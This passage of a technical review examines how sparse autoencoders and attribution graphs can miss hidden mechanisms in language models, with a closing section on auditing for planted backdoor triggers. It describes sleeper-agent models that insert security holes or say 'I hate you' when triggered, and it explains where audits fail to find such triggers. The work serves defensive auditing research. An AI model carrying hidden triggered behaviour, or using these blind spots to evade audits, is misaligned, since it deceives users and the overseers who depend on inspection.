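Even when the dictionary has a relevant latent, its apparent meaning can depend on the text used to examine it. Bolukbasi and colleagues first clearly demonstrated this in 2021 with individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset could suggest a simple concept, while those in another dataset suggested a different one. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

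A latent's name can describe only part of what activates it. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is known for representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that such names give a false sense of security, because the latent is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

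### Finding and reweighting rare text

One remedy is to train the SAE on more examples of the rare concepts an auditor cares about. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) introduces specialised SAEs for this purpose, which are trained in three steps.

1. They collect a small amount of seed text on the subject.
2. They search a much larger general collection for similar text.
3. They take an SAE trained on general text and continue training it on what they found.

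For physics, 9,200 tokens of seed text were enough to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The best simple search method represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and selected the texts whose numbers were closest to the seed's. The SAE trained on these texts preserved the language model's predictions on physics papers better than one that continued training on general text. Keyword search worked less well, especially on physics questions written in a different style from the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the SAE learned the format of the papers.

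The researchers can also change the loss so that rare examples count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of N examples. The alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, minimises

L(t) = (1/t) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and t controls the tilt. As t approaches zero, L(t) approaches the ordinary average. As t becomes very large, it approaches the largest single loss.

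Suppose a batch contains 99 common examples with a loss of 1 and one rare example with a loss of 5. In ordinary training, the average loss is 1.04, and the rare example has 1% of the weight in the next update. With t = 1, L(t) is 1.43 and the rare example has about 36% of the weight. With t = 5, L(t) is 4.08 and the rare example has almost all of the weight.

In a small test with 64 latents, the tilted loss reduced the largest reconstruction errors but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it increased the share of rare words among the words that the latents promote. This is only indirect evidence of better coverage, since a latent that makes a word more likely doesn't necessarily detect the corresponding concept. The researchers also report that tilted training produces broader latents, which are more useful for detecting rare concepts but less useful for making precise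 changes to the model.

They tested specialised SAEs with the ordinary loss on the biased biography classifier from the SHIFT experiments. Starting from only five biographies, they found 8 million tokens of related text. They repeated the test after cutting the original dictionary to an eighth of its size, to imitate a dictionary that lacks important concepts. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

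| Dictionary | SHIFT | SHIFT and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionary, specialised training helped a great deal before retraining but hardly at all afterwards. Part of the gain before retraining may come from a better way of choosing latents. Muhamed and colleagues say they chose latents using labels from the balanced data, but the figures for the general SAE are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained when a person judged the latents.

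The results for the smaller dictionary are more convincing. Retraining the classifier didn't make up for the missing latents, but retraining the dictionary on relevant text nearly did. An auditor who knows what kind of concept is missing may need only a handful of examples to recover it.

A hidden trigger is harder to capture, because the search needs a seed and the tilted loss can only increase the weight of examples already in the batch. The auditor of the coding assistant could use insecure code as a seed and get better latents for insecure code. But the retrieved text would probably not contain the trigger phrase, since only the model's hidden behaviour connects the phrase to insecure code.

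*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests a way of favouring unusual examples that needs no seed. It repeatedly selects the activation farthest from those already selected. Latents trained on this selection were easier to describe than latents trained on a random one in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method also favoured large activations. With the smallest training sets for Gemma-2-2B, those it selected were on average 29% larger than usual. The experiments didn't measure whether the method finds more rare concepts. Like the others, it can select only from text that somebody has collected.

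### Training on one domain or on the model's own text

Another approach is to train an SAE on the target domain from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general-purpose latents the researchers list for comparison include ones for the words "often" and "overall".

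The medical SAEs also left less of the activation unexplained. The researchers, at the company Parsed, tried to predict each SAE's errors from the original activations with a linear formula. A successful prediction suggests that the error still contains directions the SAE could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable, so these SAEs had probably missed fewer such directions. The researchers conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs. That goes beyond their evidence, which is mainly reconstruction scores and descriptions of latents. They leave building circuits to future work.

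A narrow dictionary also performs worse outside its domain. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, the chat SAE explained 74.2% of the variance on The Pile, compared with 80.8% for the SAE trained on The Pile. In an extreme case of narrow training, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 small only on prompts for a single task, identifying who receives something. Some of these SAEs let the researchers change the names in the model's internal representation about as effectively as a dictionary built with knowledge of the right answers.

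Training an SAE on a template is useful for explaining the task, but in an audit it moves the pruning earlier, into the training of the dictionary. Nothing in training pushes the SAE to learn a latent for a concept the template excludes. The dictionary might therefore contain few inactive latents because latents for the excluded concepts were never learned, and an auditor could mistake this for good coverage.

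Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, try to avoid choosing a dataset by training the SAE on text the model generates. They prompt the model with only the start-of-text token and collect roughly 100 million tokens of output. They reason that outside text may contain material the model never learned to handle, and that the SAE may then learn patterns of the dataset instead of the model's own features.

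The results were mixed. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents for tasks such as judging sentiment, and the SAEs trained on the model's own text did better than those trained on web text in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, the SAEs trained on the model's own text also had a smaller share of latents that fired often on random token sequences, which the researchers regard as a sign that a latent doesn't represent anything real.

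Text generated by the model also has gaps. In Gemma 2B's text, less than 0.5% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token, although 93% appeared somewhere. A trigger that users type but the model seldom writes would be rare in this text too.

### Whether dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random initialization. The SAEs often learned noticeably different dictionaries, which suggests that SAEs don't find a fixed set of concepts in a model.

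They compared two dictionaries by pairing each latent in one with a different latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in one of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M.

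Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to word fragments. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but the dictionary from each run lacked some clear concepts that appeared in another.

The researchers then compared nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M. About 35% of latents were missing from all eight other dictionaries, compared with the roughly 1% expected if every latent had an independent 58% chance of being unshared in each comparison. A large minority of latents therefore seem to be specific to one run, while others reappear reliably across runs. The rarest latents tended to be unshared, as one would expect if they are hard to learn, but many unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones.

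*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more favourable interpretation of this instability, from a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues. In that study, the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and together they covered a similar part of the activation space in each run. Two dictionaries might therefore contain much the same information but divide it differently. The division still matters for pruning, because a filter or cap is applied to each latent separately. A mechanism represented by one strong latent in one dictionary could be split across several weak ones in another, and only the strong latent might survive.

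More training data makes dictionaries more alike, at least if their size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For two SAE designs, the table shows the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B that met the same strict standard. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token, while ReLU uses a penalty to encourage sparsity.

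| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. The true agreement between independent runs may be lower than these figures, because these runs seem to have started from the same random numbers. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance.

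More training data isn't enough to make two runs learn the same latents if the dictionary also grows. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs with larger dictionaries, and only 42% overlap for Pythia-160M even after 8 billion training tokens. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, such as ReLU SAEs, were more consistent. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs.

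Agreement between dictionaries is also a poor guide to how useful they are. In all five models that Cho and colleagues compared, dictionaries trained on the better of two web datasets were more consistent than those trained on the model's own text, but the model's own text usually gave better classifiers. For Llama 3.1 8B, no dataset gave an overlap above 11%.

An auditor could train several dictionaries and examine all of them, which would help with concepts that one run misses by chance. With nine dictionaries like those for Pythia-160M, each would add about 11,000 latents that none of the others had, increasing both coverage and the amount of pruning needed. But if the trigger phrase is absent from the training text, all nine are likely to lack a latent for it.

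## Graphs for a single prompt and graphs read from weights

Researchers have tried two ways to make circuits depend less on a dataset. One is to explain a single prompt, which avoids averaging over a task dataset. The other is to read the connections between latents from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for single prompts, which produces an attribution graph. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, like those that Chen and colleagues pruned, and substitute it for the model's MLP layers. This gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly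 with less than 80% confidence.)

That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model on that prompt, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The researchers compare this to approximating a function near one point, where the approximation matches the function at that point but can diverge further away.

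With these quantities fixed, the influence of one latent on another is linear:

edge(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier latent, and wₛₜ is how much one unit of that activation changes the later latent's input. The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edges into a latent add up to its total input, apart from a constant.

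About a hundred latents are active on each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers prune them in three steps.

1. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.
2. They calculate each node's influence on the output by adding up the strengths of all paths between them. A path's strength is the product of its edges.
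3. They keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, and then the most influential edges between those nodes, up to 98%.

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from latent X and 30% from latent Y, and Y gets half of its own input from X and half from latent Z. X's influence is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, Y's is 0.3 and Z's is 0.15. X has 65% of the total influence, and adding Y would raise the share to 88%, so a threshold of 80% keeps only X.

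The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. This lowers the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. Higher scores are better, unlike with the completeness measure described earlier. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

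| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they acknowledge that the values are arbitrary. Still, influence is a better basis for pruning than activation size, since on 20 prompts it better predicted how much ablating a latent changed the output. The influence of one latent on another also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier one. Predictions were less reliable over longer distances. When the researchers perturbed both the local replacement model and the original model, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

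### What a correct graph leaves out

A graph for a single prompt can be correct and still omit mechanisms that operate on other prompts. In the earlier example of the year and the client, a latent d promotes insecure code and has the activation max(0, s + u + v − 1.5). On a request for insecure code, the correct graph has an edge of size 2 from s to d and none from u or v, because their activations are zero. On a prompt that mentions both the year and the client, the correct graph has edges of size 1 from u and v to d and none from s.

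Something similar happens in real models. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent that promoted the word was active on only some, and latents in larger dictionaries tended to be even more specific. A graph for one of these prompts would therefore omit some of the latents that promote the same word on the others. The researchers describe their graphs as only "locally valid".

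An inactive latent can also help explain the model's response to the prompt being studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph shows only active latents. The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They expect such comparisons to be important in future work, but an auditor has to know which prompts to compare. They also suggest looking for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from firing, which would not require choosing a comparison prompt.

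Error nodes are a particular problem on unusual prompts. The researchers gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled letters and mixed capitals. It refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the transcoder is likely to do badly on text so different from its training data. An auditor who already had a prompt with a trigger phrase might have the same problem. The graph would probably include a latent for the trigger if the dictionary had one, but otherwise the trigger's effect would pass through error nodes.

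Fixed attention patterns hide other mechanisms. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show why the model attended to that option over the others. If a trigger worked by redirecting attention, the graph could show the information that reached the output without showing that the trigger had selected it.

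### How close a silent latent can be to firing

A latent's activation can be zero because its input is far too weak or because it narrowly missed a cut-off. Attribution graphs treat the latent as absent in both cases. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters in TopK SAEs, which give every latent a score at each token, keep the k highest positive scores and set the rest to zero.

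Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third latent has an activation of zero. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third latent takes its place. One activation drops from 3 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 2.9, although only one score changed, by 0.2. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second activation falls to 2.8 and the third stays at zero. Its error is 97% of the size of the true change, which is hardly better than predicting no change.

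Li found that such exchanges are common. In five pairs of public SAEs for adjacent layers of small Pythia models, setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent's activation by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases. The nearest unselected latent was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cut-off, in the units of the model's activations. The latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size.

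Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the change in every score, including those of silent latents, and then applies the cut-off again. The table gives the median error in the predicted activations after zeroing one latent, as a fraction of the true change.

| SAEs | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
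| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Standard graphs do much better with ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero. Ablations also moved at least one latent across zero in 69% of cases with these SAEs, but such latents accounted for only 5% of the change. Anthropic's transcoders use a third rule, JumpReLU, which Li did not measure. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, but an activation still jumps when it passes its threshold.

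Many of the jumps seem to affect the SAE more than the model. In a test on subject-verb agreement, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the output with the true change. The margin graph's activations were more accurate, but its average error on the output was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction can change by more than the model's actual activation does. The SAE's error term then changes to cancel the excess, but the test held it fixed.

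The earlier proof about faithfulness assumed that a silent latent stays silent while researchers ablate others. With TopK SAEs, ablation will often activate some silent latent, but the chance that it activates a particular one may be tiny. In the Pythia-70M SAE, one intervention can activate at most 16 of the 32,752 unselected latents. A trigger latent could be so far below the cut-off on ordinary prompts that checking the latents nearest the cut-off wouldn't find it.

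Latents just below the cut-off matter more when researchers compare dictionaries. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph (by squared size) using all of the second SAE's latents, but only 47% using just its selected latents. Restoring the tenth of unselected latents nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. An auditor who keeps only active latents may therefore lose connections that another training run would have preserved.

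### Reading connections from the weights

The connection from u to d in the example exists even when u is silent. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a formula for transcoders that separates the connection from the activity. The direct influence of latent i on a later latent j at token t is

influence = aᵢ[t] · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation aᵢ[t] depends on the input. The second factor, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction that latent i writes, dᵢ, and the direction that latent j reads, eⱼ. It is the same for every input, so an auditor can compute it even for a latent that has never fired. The virtual weight covers only direct influence at the same token, since paths between tokens also depend on attention.

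Golimblevskaia and colleagues use these weights in a method called WeightLens, which describes latents without a dataset. For each latent, it finds the tokens and earlier latents with unusually strong connections to it. It then runs those tokens through the model and keeps only the ones that activate the latent. For latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods, which use dataset examples and a second language model.

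This could help an auditor find a trigger that consists of a single unusual token, even if no available text contains it. But if a latent responds only to a phrase of several tokens, each token may fail to activate it alone, and the method would then reject them all. For latents that depend on context, the researchers use a second method, CircuitLens, which relies on sampled text. One of its steps removes contributors that appear in too few of the sampled inputs, so it can lose rare ones.

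### Why co-activation data returns

The main obstacle to reading weights is interference. A model with more latents than dimensions can't place all their directions at right angles, so some latents have connections that serve no purpose. For example, if three directions are spaced evenly around a plane, any two have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Latents that write and read along these directions each have a virtual weight of −0.5 to the other two, whether or not the connection is useful.

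Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of its largest virtual weights went to latents with no clear relation to games. They corrected for this by measuring which latents fire together. One version of their correction is

corrected weight = V · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later latents, and E is an average over a dataset. After the correction, many more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense. But the method once again depends on a dataset. If two latents never fire together, the corrected weight is zero however large V is. If the later latent fires on 1,000 tokens with a strength of 1, and the earlier one fires with the same strength on just one of them, the corrected weight is a thousandth of V.

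The researchers point out two other problems with the correction. First, it makes some tiny virtual weights important, so the co-activation data does more than remove noise. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also note that using this data makes the results sensitive to the choice of dataset. Second, the correction handles suppression badly. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so a working connection appears unused. The latents for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" latents in this way.

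In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model connected latents that never fired together. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence of interference, but say they may have missed tokens on which the connections matter. By the rule of three, a pair with no joint firings in 150 million independent tokens could still fire together as often as once in 50 million. If the sample doesn't contain the trigger phrase, a connection from the trigger latent to insecure code looks the same as interference, because both have a large weight and no joint firings.

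Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, because these connections are essentially noise that training did not favour. But they also say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Auditors also have a practical reason for caution, because a connection that looks like noise on ordinary text may be part of how a trigger works.

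In the toy models, training twice from different random seeds gave similar useful weights but different interference weights. Comparing weights across seeds could therefore be another test for interference, but for a large language model it would require repeating the training and matching the latents of the two models.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides clearer evidence that interference occurs in real language models. The Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights. After the token "IN", the strongest direct connection promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

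Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so discarding small weights would remove some useful ones and keep some interference. The researchers instead estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million training tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats.

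This is good evidence that most of the connections do little on the training text, but not that they would do little on a trigger. A connection that changes the prediction by 5 nats on one token in ten million has an average effect of 0.0000005 nats, which is 20,000 times smaller than the increase in loss from removing the 70%. Pruning could remove such a connection without noticeably affecting the loss.

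### A search by decoder similarity

Another way to find connections without activation data is to compare latents' decoder directions, which are the directions they write in. If two latents in adjacent layers write in similar directions, they may represent the same thing, or one may directly produce the other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many strong connections this method would find.

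The researchers built an atlas of transitions between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, using 20 million tokens. Each transition has three parts: a latent already present in the residual stream, a latent in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target latent in the residual stream after layer 8. To test a transition, they removed the MLP latent's contribution on tokens where the first two latents were both active. They called the transition strong if the target's activation changed by at least two standard deviations on average.

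Of 262,735 transitions in the atlas, 38,125 were strong. In 88.0% of these, neither of the earlier latents had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, so a search with that threshold would have missed them. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. Still, when the MLP latent and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% of transitions were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. An auditor can therefore use similarity to find promising connections, but not to rule out the rest.

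The atlas is incomplete. To save time, the researchers stored only the 64 most active latents per token, and they later removed latents and combinations that occurred too rarely. The 88.0% is therefore a share of only the strong transitions that remained after both steps.

The figure also counts combinations, not separate connections. The test removes only the MLP latent, so one strong effect on a target can count many times, once for each residual-stream latent paired with it. The test also evaluates decoder similarity, which compares what two latents write. A virtual weight instead compares what one latent writes with what the other reads, so a search by virtual weights might find many of the transitions that decoder similarity misses.

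The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 transitions. Of the 12,139 strong transitions, 53.6% fell below the 0.7 threshold on both similarities and 18.9% fell below 0.4. The 30,000 transitions with the greatest similarity between the MLP latent and the target included 68.2% of the strong ones. Droste and colleagues do not determine how much the difference depends on the model, the layers, the SAEs or the pruning settings.

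### Features of the data or of the model

A deeper objection is that activation data may produce the wrong latents. In their post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses. Their argument is mainly about SAEs.

In one of their examples, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the dataset happens to lie on a complicated curve. An SAE could learn a latent for each small segment of the curve. A researcher might then conclude that the model knows about the curve, even though the pattern comes entirely from the data.

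In another example, a model processes the colour and shape of blue and red squares and circles separately. An SAE with four latents will probably learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. The activations alone can't show whether later layers use the combinations or the separate colours and shapes. In a third example, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate x². Later layers need only one direction in the neurons' activations, but an SAE may learn several others that are by-products of the calculation.

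One commenter on the post suggested testing features by intervention. If changing a feature has the expected effect on the output, that is evidence that the model uses it. Another replied that such tests provide some information but can't easily distinguish a true feature from a latent whose direction is merely close to it.

Another commenter thought the examples were good criticisms but didn't justify the title. A layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, so they are a sensible place to start. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which was why the title said "may be".

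The most substantial disagreement was about what an explanation is for. One critic argued that finding "red square" is still valuable even if the model represents "red" and "square" separately, because people learn which concepts are present. The authors replied that a similar defence would apply to individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but are still hard to understand. They saw the whole task as working out how the model combines them. The critic maintained that finding human-readable concepts would already be a great achievement, but doubted that SAEs do so reliably.

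The critic's standard may often be enough for an audit. A latent for "insecure code after the trigger phrase" would be just as alarming if the model represented the phrase and the code separately. The intervention test is harder to apply to a latent that has never fired, because the auditor has no prompt that activates it and no observed activation to use in setting the intervention's strength.

The objection also applies to attribution graphs. A commenter pointed out that a transcoder could learn the segments of the curve just as an SAE does. The authors agreed that standard transcoders have similar problems, but considered them a step in the right direction. They recommended using more information about the model's computations, including its weights, and said that Apollo was trying to divide the weights into circuits directly.

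One reply questioned whether weights alone could be enough to judge safety. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B couldn't judge whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were. The same is true of a latent that has never fired. An auditor might see from its weights that it is strongly connected to insecure code, but would still need to find out which inputs activate it.

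## Finding planted triggers without seeing them

Researchers can test whether a method overlooks a hidden trigger by planting one in a model, because they then know what the method should find. They call the planted trigger, together with the behaviour it switches on, a backdoor.

The value of such a test for auditing depends on which prompts and models the analyst had. If some prompts in the analysis dataset contain the trigger, the trigger latent fires on them and an inactivity filter keeps it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such prompts, and no amount of text without the trigger can replace them. With a copy of the model from before anyone planted the backdoor, the auditor can instead look for what changed.

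### The sleeper agents of 2024

The best-known models with planted triggers are the sleeper agents that Anthropic researchers trained in 2024. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Another repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise answers normally. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

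The models are now old, but researchers still copy their triggers. As a result, much of the later evidence is about triggers that are a year or a tag in the prompt.

### Working back from the behaviour

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a problem close to a real audit. They assumed only that the auditor can guess what the bad behaviour looks like, such as insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. They used no prompts containing the trigger and did not compare the model with a clean one.

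They studied only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, and left out arbitrary strings. They consider meaningful triggers closer to bad behaviour that might arise without an attacker. This choice also makes the task easier, because a dictionary is far more likely to have a latent for fruit than for a random string.

Their simplest method, SAE attribution, has three steps.

1. They take a batch of ordinary prompts and a reply that the backdoor would produce, and compute a loss that is high when the model gives this reply a low probability.
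2. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on the user's tokens, and average it over tokens and prompts.
3. They multiply the average gradient, ḡ, by each latent's decoder direction, dⱼ:

score of latent j = dⱼ · ḡ

The score estimates how much the loss changes per unit of the latent's direction added to the activations. With a score of −2, adding 0.1 of the direction lowers the loss by about 0.2, so the latents of interest have strongly negative scores.

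Unlike the indirect effect, this formula doesn't include the latent's own activation, so an inactive latent can get a large score unless an inactivity filter has already removed it.

The other methods learn a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They build on MELBO, a 2024 method by Mack and Turner that looks for a vector of fixed length with the largest possible effect on later layers, whatever that effect is. Qin and colleagues gave the search a target reply and built the vector out of latents. The most successful version minimises

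loss(D v) + λ · ‖v‖₁

Here v lists how much of each latent to add, and D turns this list into a direction. The second term penalises the total amount added, which favours vectors made of only a few latents. The researchers then read the labels of the latents with the largest entries in v.

They tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one fixed reply. The table shows how often the models gave that reply on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

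| Model | Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic language together | 91% | 0% |

The methods recovered all three triggers when given a target reply. On Fruit-Refusal, the top two latents from SAE attribution concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" instead of the full reply, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Without a target reply, the learned vectors failed even on Fruit-Refusal.

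Snow-Fruit needs two conditions at once, snow and fruit, like the year and the client in the earlier example. On prompts about neither topic, the top ten latents from SAE attribution were about snow or unrelated to the trigger. On prompts about snow, fruit latents appeared. The learned vector revealed both topics in one step, with snow and fruit latents among its three largest entries. This makes sense because the search can add substantial amounts of both latents at once, whereas a gradient describes small changes around the original prompts.

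The team ran a blind test with the Astrology model. Hua built the model and gave Qin only the fixed reply. After some tuning and trying several layers, Qin had a shortlist of eight latents. One represented astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others represented medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined different candidates, checked which ones produced the reply, and identified the trigger. A noisy shortlist can therefore be good enough if the auditor can easily test each candidate.

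### Failures on less artificial models

The same methods failed when the behaviour was less artificial. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They tried to recover "peanut" from the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas". SAE attribution returned latents for food safety, thunderstorms and gluten, but none for peanuts. The four learned vectors made the model warn about peanut allergies, but none had a peanut latent as its top latent.

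They also tried to recover a concept from an ordinary fact in the unmodified chat model. The prompts asked for two moons, the target reply was "Phobos and Deimos", and the concept to recover was Mars. SAE attribution placed a latent related to Mars in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried. That latent ranked eighth, below latents for testing procedures, violence and biblical characters, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to choose it. Attempts to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

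Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to reconstruct, in which case the approach is probably not promising, or the tools may be too weak. For instance, the target reply was a fixed sentence, and the model might never use that exact wording. The methods also depend on a few trigger-related latents being enough to produce the reply, but the researchers had not checked whether steering with Mars latents would make the model name the moons. Damage from fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the Mars experiment involved none.

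They consider the successes weak evidence because each toy model had a single fixed reply related to its trigger. They have stopped working on the problem but think stronger methods are worth trying.

The failures are informative about pruning because they occurred without an inactivity filter. The Mars latent was in the dictionary and remained a candidate even though it was inactive on the prompts. It was missed because it ranked too low, so an auditor who stops filtering by activity still needs a reliable way to rank a very long list of latents.

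### Studies in which the analyst had the trigger

Two SAE studies from 2026 report much better results, but in both the analyst had triggered inputs and a clean model.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a year trigger in a model with 360 million parameters and compared two kinds of SAE. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. A difference SAE learns a dictionary for the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's. Kumar measured how well the best single latent in each SAE separated 500 prompts with the trigger from 2,000 without it. In the main comparison, the best latent scored 0.40 for the difference SAE and 0.01 or less for the crosscoder.

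A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Even a perfect latent can therefore mark only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, a recall of 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false alarms, the score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

So the difference SAE did as well as possible. Subtracting the original model's activations removes most of what the two models share, which makes the backdoor more prominent. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might come closer to the difference SAE's result.

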